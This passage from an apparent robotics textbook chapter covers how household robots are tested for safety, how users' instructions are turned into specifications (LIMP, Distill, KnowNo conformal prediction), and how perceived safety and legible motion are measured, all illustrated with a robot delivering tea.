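Testing works for any policy because it only requires running the policy and checking the records. In falsification, engineers deliberately search for a failure by steering the tests towards starting situations with small margins. One violation proves that the policy is incorrect for the tested range of situations, but failing to find one does not by itself prove that the policy is correct.

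Trials chosen at random do support a statistical conclusion. Suppose the robot makes 200 independent deliveries without exceeding the tilt limit. If its true violation rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{200}$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{200} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 1.49\%.$$

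If the true violation rate were above 1.5%, 200 trials in a row without a violation would happen less than one time in twenty. The true rate could be far lower, but the trials can't show that. For a household that asks for ten drinks a day, a rate of 1.5% would mean about one violation a week.

After $n$ trials without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is roughly $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand deliveries therefore takes about 3,000 such trials. Supporting a claim of 99.999% reliability takes about 300,000, which at five minutes each is nearly three years of continuous running. Corsi and colleagues call testing on that scale infeasible.

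The calculation also assumes that future deliveries resemble the trials. If the engineers ran all 200 in one kitchen with one mug, the bound applies only to that kitchen and that mug. Small changes can matter. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues reran the winning policy from a 2025 household robotics contest, using its published parameters and the same random seeds (*How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, 2026). On three tasks, its score differed from the official one by more than 27%. They suspect that tiny variations in how the simulator draws light and shadow caused the difference.

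### Scoring only the final state

That contest used BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark of 1,000 household activities. Each task has a list of sub-goals, and the score is the fraction that hold at the end:

$$Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is 1 if sub-goal $i$ holds in the final state and 0 otherwise. Such a score can't capture "the mug never tilts past 15 degrees", because any two trajectories that end in the same state receive the same mark. In one recorded attempt at tidying a kitchen, the robot dropped a food mixer on its way to the cabinet. It got full credit for the mixer, and lost a quarter of the total only because it left the cabinet open.

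Rasouli and colleagues therefore multiply each $g_i$ by two more factors. One becomes 0 if an object that should stand upright, such as a mug or a kettle, ends up more than 30 degrees from its original orientation. The other becomes 0 if the robot drops or mishandles something fragile, electrical or full. On this safety-adjusted score, the kitchen attempt falls from 0.75 to 0.50.

They applied it to the contest's top two policies on 20 tasks. The average scores fell only slightly, from 0.256 to 0.239 for the winner and from 0.192 to 0.173 for the runner-up. The winner mishandled target objects in 17 of the 20 tasks, but its score fell in only seven of them. In the others, the sub-goals concerned had mostly failed anyway and had earned no points to lose. The policies also tended to get stuck early, which left them less opportunity to do damage. The effect was larger where they made progress.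 On the task of bringing water, the runner-up's score fell from 0.400 to 0.267.

Another version of the score also gives points for leaving supporting objects, such as tables and chopping boards, where they were, so it again rewards a robot that never moves. On the cabbage-cooking task, the winner achieved none of the sub-goals, disturbed some of the kitchenware and scored 0.389, less than the 0.556 a robot would have scored by standing still.

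### SafeVLA-Bench: checking the whole trajectory

The most extensive test of correctness for VLA models so far applies STL to whole trajectories. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, took two existing simulated benchmarks, left their tasks and success criteria alone, and recorded what happened along the way. (Their lead author is not the Fan of LEAP.) They tested 24 policies over 22,500 episodes. Eighteen policies ran on LIBERO, where an arm manipulates objects on a tabletop, and nine ran on kitchen tasks from RoboCasa-365, with some policies appearing in both. The checks fall into eight families:

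| What the constraint limits | Limit | Where the limit comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Force between arm and furniture | 200 N | ISO/TS 15066, on robots working beside people |
| Force between held object and furniture | 200 N | The same document |
| Largest force at any contact | 200 N | The same document |
| Movement of objects not involved in the task | 5 mm | Boundary between touching and pushing |
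| Tilt of a held object while the robot carries it | 15° | Stand-in for spilling or tipping |
| Downward slip of a held object | 2 cm | Sign of a poor grip before an obvious drop |
| Torque at the arm's joints | 87 N·m | Hardware limit of the simulated arm |
| Contact between parts of the arm | None | Shape of the arm |

Not every constraint applies to every task. The tilt limit, for example, doesn't apply to an empty bowl, or to a wine bottle that the robot has to tilt by about 60 degrees to slide into a rack. Each task has between three and seven active constraints, and an episode counts as safe if the smallest margin among them is at least zero. To compare violations measured in different units, such as newtons and degrees, the benchmark also scores the severity of each violation from 0 at the limit to 1 at a clearly severe level, usually twice the limit. A 201 N bump and a 500 N impact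 both count as violations, but they get very different severity scores.

Fifteen of the tabletop policies completed more than 90% of their tasks, but between 18% and 28% of their episodes were unsafe. Even the best of them, VLA-Adapter, succeeded in 97.6% of episodes but had a violation in 18.0%.

In the kitchens, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successful episodes contained a violation. More capable policies were not safer. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed 81.9% of its tasks and GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 completed 43.1%, but their shares of safe episodes were similar, at 50.1% and 52.0%. Nearly half of Xiaomi-Robotics-1's additional successes were unsafe, so it produced almost twice as many unsafe successes as GigaWorld-Policy-0.1.

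Fan and colleagues tested whether a policy could look safe here by doing nothing, by checking how often a robot failed at its task without ever touching anything. This never happened in most combinations of policy and task suite, and the highest share was 7.2%. Failed episodes were more dangerous than successful ones, since 58% of them contained a violation, compared with 22% of successes.

The tilt results apply directly to the mug. Where the tilt limit applied in the kitchens, the robot violated it in 46.9% of episodes, typically holding the object past 15 degrees for nearly three continuous seconds. Excessive forces typically lasted only a twentieth of a second on the tabletop and a fifth of a second in the kitchens, with little gradual decline in the margin beforehand. A monitor that responds only once the margin shrinks might therefore limit a long tilt, but it would have almost no chance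 of preventing a sudden knock.

Some violations may be due more to the rules than to the policies. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every policy broke a constraint in every successful episode. The violation rate alone doesn't show whether the task requires firm contact, in which case the constraint should be relaxed, or whether all the policies learned the same bad behaviour.

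The overall rates also depend heavily on the limits. Halving the force limit to 100 N lowers the average share of safe kitchen episodes from 49.1% to 26.3%, while raising it to 500 N increases the share to 76.8%. The ranking of policies is more stable under moderate changes. Under a more lenient rule that ignores excess force lasting only a single time step, the fifteen strong tabletop policies still had violations in 10% to 22% of episodes, and 26% to 46% of successful kitchen episodes were still unsafe. The gap between success and safety therefore looks real, but a figure such as "half of kitchen episodes are unsafe" means little without the limits used to calculate it.

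Justifying a limit can be harder than writing it down. As an exercise, Fan and colleagues added a ninth constraint, which limited twisting loads where the robot touches something. It took about 35 lines of code, and rescoring 600 stored episodes took 1.3 seconds. They left it out of the results because they could not justify the number they had chosen.

All these limits are proxies for harm. The simulated containers hold no liquid, so the benchmark measures tilt instead of spills. The simulator also smooths out very brief impacts, which makes its force readings approximate. A small trial on a real, low-cost arm suggests that unsafe successes also occur outside simulation. In four of 26 successful attempts to put a packaged item in a box, the item slipped or fell from the gripper early and landed in the box anyway. One of the researchers judged these cases from video, and the trial covered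 only two of the eight families.

The simulated scenes contain no people. The 200 N limit comes from a document about robots touching people, but here it mostly applies to contact with furniture and objects. The benchmark records the arm's speed but doesn't score it, partly because speed is hard to translate into household risk when nobody is nearby. The simulations also don't provide the measurements needed to assess heat or distance from people. Carrying the mug level over the visitor's lap would therefore break none of the eight constraints.

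## Intent: doing what the user meant

The manufacturer wrote the specification before the owner made her request, so it leaves out what she wanted. People use "intent" for what someone said, what they meant, and what they would approve of afterwards, and a robot can satisfy any one of these and fail another.

### Said, meant and endorsed

Her words, "bring me my tea", require only that the robot bring the tea to her, and leaving the mug at the far edge of the table arguably counts. She meant somewhere within reach of her free hand, but she probably had no exact spot in mind, so several places fit her meaning equally well. If the robot picks one of them and the mug leaves a ring on a letter she had forgotten about, she will wish it had picked another, but it did nothing contrary to what she meant.

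She didn't mention the phone call either, but she covered the phone and kept her request to four words, which made it fairly plain that she wanted the tea delivered quietly. If the robot announces the tea anyway, and by luck this gives her an excuse to get rid of a tedious salesman, she may be delighted, even though the robot went against what she meant.

A user can get exactly what she meant and still regret her request. Suppose she asks a robot for a cup of tea, and it brings the tea hot, silently and within reach, as she intended. She then notices that her visitor has nothing to drink and wishes she had asked for two cups. If the robot had brought two unprompted, she would have endorsed the result even though she had meant to ask for only one.

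The intent requirement, as defined earlier, concerns what the user meant. The words alone leave out too much. Endorsement comes too late to guide the delivery and depends partly on facts that nobody knew when she asked. A robot that acted on its forecast of her later verdict could also override clear requests, for instance by withholding tea at ten in the evening because she will sleep badly. Her reactions are still good evidence of what she meant, and a later chapter covers methods that infer a reward from behaviour. (Whether a robot should carry out a harmful request, however clear, is a question of acceptability.)

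Listeners recover unspoken meaning partly by assuming that speakers cooperate. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) applies the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation to kitchen robots. On this account, people give as much information as the listener needs and leave out what is obvious. A robot making a salad therefore shouldn't ask whether to wash the vegetables, and anyone who wants them unwashed has to say so.

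### Goal and manner, user and designer

The goal of a request is the result it should bring about. The manner is how the robot gets there, including its route, speed, noise and order of work. The two overlap a little. For example, if tea has to arrive hot, the robot can't walk too slowly. People differ in which they care about more. One participant in a study by Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, wrote that "the procedure is more important than the end result for me", reasoning that people often make mistakes without exact instructions and that a robot would probably make more.

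The user's intent can also conflict with the designers'. Suppose the manufacturer made the robot announce hot drinks so that nobody knocks them over. When the robot makes that announcement during the call, it follows the designers' intent but does the opposite of what the owner meant. Designers decide in advance for every household, and the 15-degree tilt limit expresses their intent. The owner decides for herself on one occasion, so to check the robot against her intent, somebody or something has to write a specification for her request when she makes it.

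### LIMP: turning an instruction into a formula

LIMP (Language Instruction Grounding for Motion Planning) builds such a specification automatically. *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (Quartey, Rosen et al., 2024) demonstrates it on a mobile robot with an arm. In the main example, someone tells the robot to bring a green plush toy to the whiteboard in front of it, and to watch out for another robot in front of the toy.

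First, a language model translates the instruction into linear temporal logic (LTL). This is a relative of signal temporal logic whose basic statements are simply true or false, such as "the robot is near the toy". The result is

$$\mathcal{F}(A \wedge \mathcal{F}(B \wedge \mathcal{F}(C \wedge \neg D \wedge \mathcal{F}E))).$$

$\mathcal{F}$ means "eventually" and $\neg$ means "not". $A$ stands for being near the toy, $B$ for having picked it up, $C$ for being near the whiteboard, $D$ for being near the other robot, and $E$ for having released the toy at the whiteboard. The nesting sets the order because each "eventually" applies from the moment the previous condition holds.

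Next, LIMP connects the words to objects. The robot has already toured the building with a depth camera and made a three-dimensional map. Vision models find every plush toy, whiteboard and robot in the stored images, and the software places them on the map. It then uses eight spatial relations, such as "next to" and "in front of", to select the ones the instruction describes. It works out these relations from a fixed viewpoint, the origin of the map, so if the owner says "the mug on the left" from her sofa, LIMP may choose the one on her right.

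The third step turns the formula into a plan. Software compiles the formula into an automaton, a diagram whose states record progress on the task and whose arrows give the conditions for moving between states. The planner chooses a path from the start state to the finish. For each arrow on that path, it either runs a ready-made skill, such as picking something up, or plans a route on a map marked with goal regions and regions to avoid.

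The user can review the interpretation before the robot moves. LIMP lists the objects it extracted and translates the sub-goals into English (for example, the robot should be near the toy and not yet have picked it up). It then prompts the user with "Does this match your intention?" If the user answers no and explains why, the language model writes a new formula.

Quartey reports an evaluation on 150 instructions in five real environments, without the review step. It compares LIMP with NLMap-SayCan, in which a language model chooses a sequence of sub-tasks, and Code-as-Policies, in which a language model writes a control program. All three used the same version of GPT-4, from 2023. The percentages are the share of instructions for which the plan met every constraint in the instruction:

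| Kind of instruction | Number | LIMP | NLMap-SayCan | Code-as-Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed descriptions of objects | 24 | 79% | 75% | 46% |
| Complex language, some with unstated details | 25 | 76% | 96% | 68% |
| Simple, regular phrasing | 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Complex ordering of events | 37 | 65% | 35% | 38% |
| Ordering combined with spatial descriptions | 39 | 79% | 38% | 38% |

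LIMP has a large advantage when the instruction specifies an order or something to avoid, such as never returning to the lift after seeing the front desk. It did worse than NLMap-SayCan on the 25 instructions with complex language, with 19 successful plans against 24. In one of these instructions, a speaker who likes fruit wants "something I would like" put on the yellow sofa. Quartey explains that LIMP's translation step isn't designed to propose an object when the speaker doesn't name one, whereas NLMap-SayCan can suggest fruits. So the system with the most explicit specification was weaker on implicit preferences, although the gap is only five instructions.

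### A correct plan for the wrong formula

Quartey describes LIMP's plans as correct by construction, but only relative to the translated formula, the map and the modelled actions. A mistranslated instruction therefore produces a correct plan for the wrong task.

In the plush-toy formula, for example, the condition $\neg D$ sits in the same bracket as $C$, so it applies only at the moment when the robot is near the whiteboard. A route that brushes past the other robot on the way there would satisfy the formula. Someone who says "watch out" presumably means the whole way, which calls for an "until" operator requiring the robot to stay away from the other robot until the job is done. LIMP's route planner treats regions to avoid as obstacles, so the real robot may well keep its distance, but the formula doesn't require it to. A user who reviewed the sub-goal in English, roughly "near the whiteboard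 and not near the robot", would probably approve it.

In the tea example, the owner's review would also miss some of what she wants, because LIMP's formulas use only three robot predicates: near, pick and release. She would see that the robot plans to go to the mug, pick it up, come to her and release it at the table, and she would rightly approve. But the formula has no symbol for silence, for keeping the mug level or for her free hand, so she can't check any of them. The release skill only raises or lowers the arm and lets go. Quartey and Rosen's team left smarter placement to future work, so nothing she approved determines whether the mug lands within reach. LIMP also assumes that the room hasn't changed since the robot mapped it, but the visitor may have sat down since then.

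A newer language model would probably translate more accurately than the 2023 one, but it still couldn't express a wish that the formula has no vocabulary for.

### Distill: removing what the user didn't mean

Instructions can also contain too much. Li and Porfirio argue that ordinary language tends to be too vague and step-by-step programs too specific. They define a user's ground-truth intent as an expression that contains everything necessary (sufficient) and nothing more (minimal). Their example is a hospital robot told to fetch medication, take it to room 1201 and hand it to the patient. If the patient is in the hallway, a robot that follows these steps will pass the patient on its way to the room and then have to turn back.

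The Distill interface takes users through five stages. They describe the task in their own words, then build a list of steps from a menu of actions. Software removes steps that later ones imply, such as picking up the ibuprofen before delivering it, and users can put any of them back. For each remaining step, users say whether they care about that specific action or only its outcome. Finally, they group the steps whose order doesn't matter. Users are directly asked to distinguish goal from manner in the fourth stage, but not in LIMP's review.

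Li and Porfirio tried this online with 61 people. About half were assigned the task of getting ibuprofen to a patient and an X-ray file to a doctor, and the others invented their own tasks. The software's filter cut the average list from 9.5 steps to 4.5 for the assigned task and from 5.9 to 3.1 for the invented ones. When the researchers moved items around the simulated hospital, the robot also needed fewer actions to complete the assigned task, averaging 17.8 with the final lists and 25.1 with the original ones. These two averages cover only the 21 participants, out of 28 with usable data, whose lists achieved both outcomes.

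Li and Porfirio take the small number of user changes as a sign of high agreement with the filter, but the evidence is mixed. On the assigned task, 57% of users left the filter's choices alone. On tasks of their own, only 43% did so, and 40% restored at least one deleted step. Some users who changed nothing may have just accepted the default.

A shorter list of steps isn't necessarily closer to what the user meant. If the owner tells the robot to walk behind the sofa on its way to her, a filter that checks only results could well delete that step because the robot can deliver the tea without it. But the step may keep hot tea away from the visitor, so users need the option to restore deleted steps.

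The study also suggests that people don't always mean words like "then" literally. Li and Porfirio checked whether people who used ordering words, such as "then", or grouping words, such as "both", also chose a matching arrangement of steps. Among participants with the assigned task, 86% had at least one match anywhere in their response, compared with only 43% of those with their own task. A translator that turns every "then" into a nested "eventually" will often impose an order that the speaker didn't care about.

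### Asking when more than one meaning is plausible

A robot can ask the user only when it is unsure, instead of having them review every interpretation. This requires a usable measure of uncertainty, and models tend to be overconfident. *CLARA* (2026) found that large vision-language models overestimate how well they understand vague commands. It also found that targeted questions brought the results closer to what users wanted, though it did not show this on working robots.

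The usual starting point is KnowNo, a method from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) that uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction. In one example, someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the software reads the probability it gives to each. Conformal prediction uses past cases to set the probability below which the robot may ignore an option.

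Suppose engineers have nine past requests for which they know what the user meant. The model's confidence in the right option was 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.72, 0.61, 0.35 and 0.12. Each request gets a score of one minus this confidence, so the scores run from 0.05 up to 0.65 and 0.88. With $N$ past requests and a tolerated error rate of $\epsilon$, the engineers take the score at position

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil,$$

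counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a target of 80%, $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the position is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$. The eighth score is 0.65, so the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least $1 - 0.65 = 0.35$. If only one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks.

Now the owner asks for tea on two different evenings:

| Where the tea should go | First evening | Second evening |
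|---|---|---|
| On the table by her free hand | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Into her hand | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| On her desk | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| In the kitchen until the call ends | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Something else | 0.02 | 0.01 |

On the first evening two options reach 0.35, so the robot asks whether she wants the mug on the table or in her hand. On the second evening only the table does, so the robot puts the mug there without asking. If the engineers raise the target to 90%, they have to use the ninth score, 0.88, which lowers the threshold to 0.12, and the robot asks on the second evening too. A 95% target needs at least 19 examples, because with only nine the formula requires a tenth score.

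If the new request comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are ranked. The new score therefore has an eight in ten chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest old score, and in that case the right option is among those the robot keeps. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, but a worse model makes the robot ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues switched their language model to GPT-3.5, 87% of plans were still right, but the robot needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

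### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is an average over requests, so a robot with an 80% guarantee might understand nearly every request for tea but misunderstand most requests about medicine. In its simplest form, the guarantee is also an average over possible sets of past examples, so an unlucky set could give a lower rate. Ren and colleagues correct for this by using 400 examples and adjusting the threshold so that the guaranteed rate holds with 99% probability for the set they drew.

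The new request must also resemble the old ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) formally states this condition as exchangeability, which means roughly that shuffling the old and new cases together would make no statistical difference. Examples from other people's homes may not meet this condition for this owner. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect examples with its owner, who would tell it what she meant each time.

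The guarantee of completing the task also assumes that the user answers questions truthfully, the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, and the robot can carry out whatever step it chooses. The last assumption often failed. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. That was still much better than the 51% it completed without asking questions.

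Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Their system draws ten possible movement sequences from the learned policy, predicts where each would lead and has a vision-language model describe the outcomes. A second model chooses among the descriptions or picks "none of the above". If several options pass the conformal threshold, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" passes, the robot asks a person to take over and correct its movements, and later trains on the correction.

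They also have the model list possible hidden intents before it judges the options. Someone asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten sequences happen to use the right-hand hole. A model that looks only at these options becomes almost certain that right is correct. Yuan and colleagues instead compute

$$P(y \mid L) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid \theta)\,P(\theta \mid L),$$

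where $L$ is the instruction, $y$ is an option and $\theta$ is something the person might have meant. If the model gives left-handedness a 10% chance, then "none of the above" gets about 10% as well, because none of the ten sequences would suit a left-handed person. In trials with ambiguous instructions, clarifying questions raised the success rate by 15% over a version that never asked. The guarantee assumes that the descriptions are faithful to the outcomes. A description such as "places the mug beside her" may be true and still omit the route over the visitor's lap.

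KnowNo has a similar limitation, since its guarantee covers only the choice between written options. If every option describes where to put the tea and none mentions noise, the robot can be rightly confident that the tea goes on the table and still announce it during the call. Even a fully clarified instruction helps only if the policy responds to it, and a later chapter describes experiments in which policies ignore their instructions.

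Researchers are also trying to improve the confidence scores. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model for use with conformal prediction. Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods on 1,000 pairs of clear and ambiguous kitchen instructions, and all three struggled. They suspect that the probabilities a language model gives its answers are a poor measure of uncertainty, though the newest models they tried were GPT-4 and Llama 3.

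Their dataset also separates ambiguities by whether a question is welcome. A robot should always ask about a personal preference, such as a ceramic mug or a glass one, but should seldom ask about common sense. Obvious questions are more forgivable when safety is involved. These categories don't account for when the robot asks. Asking aloud where to put the mug would interrupt the call that the owner didn't want disturbed. The robot may do better to guess, since she can easily move the mug a few inches if it is wrong. A metal bowl in a running microwave is harder to put right, so a question about it is worth the interruption.

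## Acceptability to the people nearby: comfort and social norms

The owner can correct the robot if it misunderstands her request, but the visitor on the sofa has given it no instruction to interpret. Whether the visitor finds the delivery acceptable depends partly on how safe they feel and partly on whether the robot behaves as people expect in somebody's living room.

### Perceived safety and social appropriateness

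Perceived safety is a person's judgement of how safe they are near a robot. *Integrating Perceptions* (Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi, 2025) contrasts it with physical safety, which engineers can calculate from distances, speeds and directions of movement. A robot can seem threatening even if its worst possible collision would cause only minor injuries.

A robot's behaviour is socially appropriate if it fits the norms that apply where it is working. Norms are shared expectations about how to behave in a given situation. For example, people in many places expect others to knock before entering a bedroom.

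Physical safety doesn't ensure comfort or respect for social norms. Suppose the robot carries the tea in a sealed flask and stops with its gripper 20 cm from the visitor's face. Nothing can spill, and the robot stays within any limit on contact force because it touches nobody, but the visitor may well be frightened. Or suppose it rolls slowly into the guest room to look for a mug while the visitor is getting changed. They may not feel in any danger, but they will rightly think it should have knocked. People can also feel safe when they aren't. A visitor absorbed in a magazine may be relaxed while scalding tea passes over their legs.

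A robot can please its user and still make people nearby uncomfortable or break social norms. For example, its owner may be happy with a delivery that passes over a visitor's lap, and she may be too busy with a call to notice the route.

Comfort and conformity to norms are evidence about acceptability, but they aren't enough to establish it. A polite guest will tolerate a lot, but tolerance is only acceptance, which the next chapter distinguishes from acceptability.

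### Questionnaires, distances and choices

Researchers usually measure perceived safety with a questionnaire, but their questions differ, so two studies that report a "safety" score may not be measuring the same thing. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) combined four statements into one score for safety and comfort: feeling safe beside the robot, being confident that it wouldn't hit you, feeling uncomfortable with it (scored in reverse) and believing that it likes you. *Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) measured how secure, relaxed, comfortable and in control of their own safety people felt. Pandey and colleagues used a single seven-point question running from "unsafe" to "overly safe", so the top of their scale isn't obviously the best answer.

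People fill in questionnaires after encountering the robot, when a half-second fright may have faded. Heart rate and skin conductance can register the fright as it happens, but excitement raises them too.

Distance is easier to measure. Research on personal space divides the surroundings of a person into an intimate zone (up to 0.46 m), a personal zone (to 1.2 m), a social zone (to 3.7 m) and a public zone beyond that. Pandey and colleagues turn these zones into a safety index between 0 and 1:

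$$\text{index} = \left(\frac{d - b - D_{\min}}{D_{\max} - D_{\min}}\right)^{\rho}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the person and the robot, and $b$ is the distance the robot needs to stop. If the two are closing at speed $v$ and the robot's maximum deceleration is $a$, then $b = v^2/2a$. If they are moving apart, $b$ counts as negative. $D_{\min}$ and $D_{\max}$ can be the edges of the intimate and public zones. A fraction below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. The exponent $\rho$ adjusts the index to the person, and a lower value means that the person rates the same approach as safer.

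Suppose the robot is 2 m from the visitor, approaching at 0.5 m/s, and can brake at 1 m/s². Its stopping distance is 0.125 m, so the fraction is $(2 - 0.125 - 0.46)/(3.7 - 0.46) \approx 0.44$. With $\rho = 1$, the index is 0.44. For someone relaxed about robots, with $\rho = 0.3$, it is 0.78, and for someone nervous, with $\rho = 2$, it is 0.19. The index does not depend on what the robot is carrying, so a robot with scalding tea gets the same score as one with a folded towel.

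Researchers can also ask people to choose between behaviours. This avoids the problem that one person's 5 out of 7 may be another's 6. But a choice shows only which behaviour someone prefers, and they might object to all of the options, or to none.

### Waiting for a robot and watching it pass

Pandey and colleagues tested their index in a simulated medical evacuation with 61 people recruited at the University of Georgia, whose average age was 20. Thirty-one played casualties, whom a wheeled robot collected and carried along an 11-metre route. The other 30 were bystanders who stood along the route and watched. Everyone went through six runs. The robot drove itself slowly (0.3 m/s) in two runs and fast (0.75 m/s) in another two, and a hidden human operator drove it at 0.5 m/s in the remaining two.

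Bystanders rated their general safety at an average of 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.23 for casualties. Some of that difference may come from the ride. But casualties also gave lower ratings when asked about particular stages of the run, with an average of 3.85 out of 5, compared with 4.29 for bystanders. Pandey and colleagues expected this gap because casualties knew the robot was coming towards them.

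In the living room, the owner is the one waiting for the robot, so she might feel less safe than her guest. However, the bystanders in the study only watched a robot drive past, which is much less alarming than having a hot drink carried over your lap. The study supports the general point that a person's role affects how safe they feel, but we can't predict from it how this guest would feel.

$\rho$ describes how a person's rating compares with what distance and speed alone would predict. Its fitted values averaged 0.29 for casualties and 0.97 for bystanders, but the lower value does not necessarily mean that casualties were more relaxed than bystanders. The robot came right up to the casualties, so even a moderate rating from them was higher than the distances implied.

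In a second, more serious discrepancy, the casualties' own ratings rose from 3.58 to 4.11 between the first and second runs of each kind, while their fitted index fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Pandey and colleagues conclude from the index that repeated exposure made casualties feel less safe. But the index is meant to reproduce what people report, so the ratings are better evidence, and they suggest that people were getting used to the robot.

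### Legible and predictable motion

A robot's motion also affects what people nearby can work out about it. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two easily confused properties. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently from the motion.

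The owner knows where her tea is going, so she expects the robot to come straight to her. The visitor may not have heard the request. If the robot sets off roughly towards both of them, the visitor can't tell for the first few seconds whether the mug is coming their way. A robot that swings wide towards the owner's side from the start takes a less efficient route but makes its destination clear earlier.

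Dragan and her coauthors express this mathematically. They assume that observers expect a robot to move efficiently, and they give each path a cost that is higher the less efficient it is. The predictable path is the one with the lowest cost. For legibility, let $V_G(q)$ be the lowest cost of getting from position $q$ to goal $G$. If the robot started at $S$ and is now at $Q$, the probability that an observer gives to $G$ is proportional to

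$$\exp\big(V_G(S) - V_G(Q)\big)\,P(G),$$

where $P(G)$ is how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand. The difference in the exponent is the progress the robot has made towards $G$. A legible path keeps the probability of the true goal as high as possible during the journey, with extra weight on the beginning.

With made-up costs, and two ends of the table that seem equally likely at the outset, one second of movement might look like this:

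| | Direct path | Path that swings wide |
|---|---|---|
| Cost left to the owner's end | 5.0 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 4.3 |
| Cost left to the visitor's end | 5.0 → 4.4 | 5.0 → 5.3 |
| Observer's probability for the owner's end | 55% | 73% |

The wide path makes slightly less progress towards the owner, but it is more legible because it moves away from the visitor's end, which makes it much less plausible that the robot is heading there.

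Exaggerating a robot's motion can make its goal clearer, but Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that too much exaggeration confused observers and made them less confident about the goal. They therefore limited how far a legible path could depart from the efficient one.

In 2015, Dragan and colleagues tested whether this matters when people work with a real robot. Eighteen people filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. Each person worked with three kinds of motion: legible, predictable, and "functional", which only had to reach the cup without hitting anything. The researchers deliberately made the functional condition a bad case by picking the least legible paths from a small set.

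When the cups stood close together, people identified the right one 33% faster with legible motion than with predictable motion. They didn't finish the order significantly faster, partly because some of them looked back at the robot to check their guess. Twelve of the 18 people preferred legible motion overall.

But participants rated legible and predictable motion equally for safety and comfort, and functional motion lower. Knowing sooner which cup the robot was reaching for didn't make them feel safer. Perhaps they felt safe enough already. Most stayed surprisingly comfortable even with the erratic functional motion, and Dragan and colleagues suspect that the laboratory setting made them trust the robot too much. With 18 participants, the study may also have been too small to detect a slight difference.

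Later evidence is more favourable. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites studies in which legible motion improved perceived safety, comfort and trust. Taken with the 2015 result, this suggests that legible motion can bring these benefits but doesn't always do so.

The experiment also exposed a weakness of questionnaires. Participants tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, and some described it as direct or efficient, although it was less efficient by design. When 16 other people watched videos online without having to guess a cup, about 70% said the predictable motion was closer to what they had expected. People who found a motion easy to work with seem to have decided afterwards that they had expected it.

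### Passing a robot in a corridor

Shiba and colleagues at Woven by Toyota, a Toyota subsidiary, studied how a delivery robot should pass residents in the corridors of apartment buildings. The robot is 65 cm wide and 125 cm high, and it travels at 0.4 m/s. They began with a pilot study of ten people in which a hidden operator controlled the robot. The robot stopped at a set distance from the person, kept to one side all the way, or started in the middle and moved aside at a set distance.

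In initial trials, the robot reacted to people at distances from 2 to 10 m. At 2 and 4 m it swerved so abruptly that people felt less safe, so the pilot compared 6, 8 and 10 m. Participants liked the robot to move aside, but they found 6 m uncomfortably close and some found 10 m confusing, so the researchers chose 8 m. Stopping generally got the lowest ratings. Keeping to one side made some people anxious because they couldn't tell whether the robot might suddenly change position.

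The shorter distances may have felt abrupt because the robot can move sideways at no more than 0.2 m/s. At that speed, shifting by 35 cm takes nearly two seconds, during which the gap between the robot and a person walking towards it at 1.2 m/s shrinks by about 2.8 m. If the robot starts to shift when the person is only 2 m away, it can't finish before they meet.

In the main study, 42 company employees each met a self-driving robot in a mock corridor, both head-on and at a blind corner. The researchers compared the early lane change with holding a constant speed, slowing down within 1.2 m, and stopping within 1.2 m. In the head-on encounters, the early lane change scored 5.15 out of 7 for safety and 5.49 for smoothness, significantly better than every alternative. It scored 5.43 for politeness, which was better than constant speed and slowing down but not better than stopping. People didn't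 walk any faster as a result, though some felt they had.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reacting early. The lane-changing robot also ended up 20 cm closer to the wall than the others, which left people more room, and moving aside let them see that it had noticed them. One participant said they felt secure once they could tell that the robot was recognising them and taking action. The sample is narrow, since everyone worked for the company and had lived for at least a year in Japan, where passing on the left is normal.

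At the blind corner, no behaviour was clearly better. Some people wanted the robot to slow down, stop or change lanes as a sign that it had seen them. Others preferred it to carry on smoothly and let them step aside. A living room is more like the corner than the straight corridor, because the robot rarely has 8 m to show what it will do.

### Disagreement about appropriate behaviour

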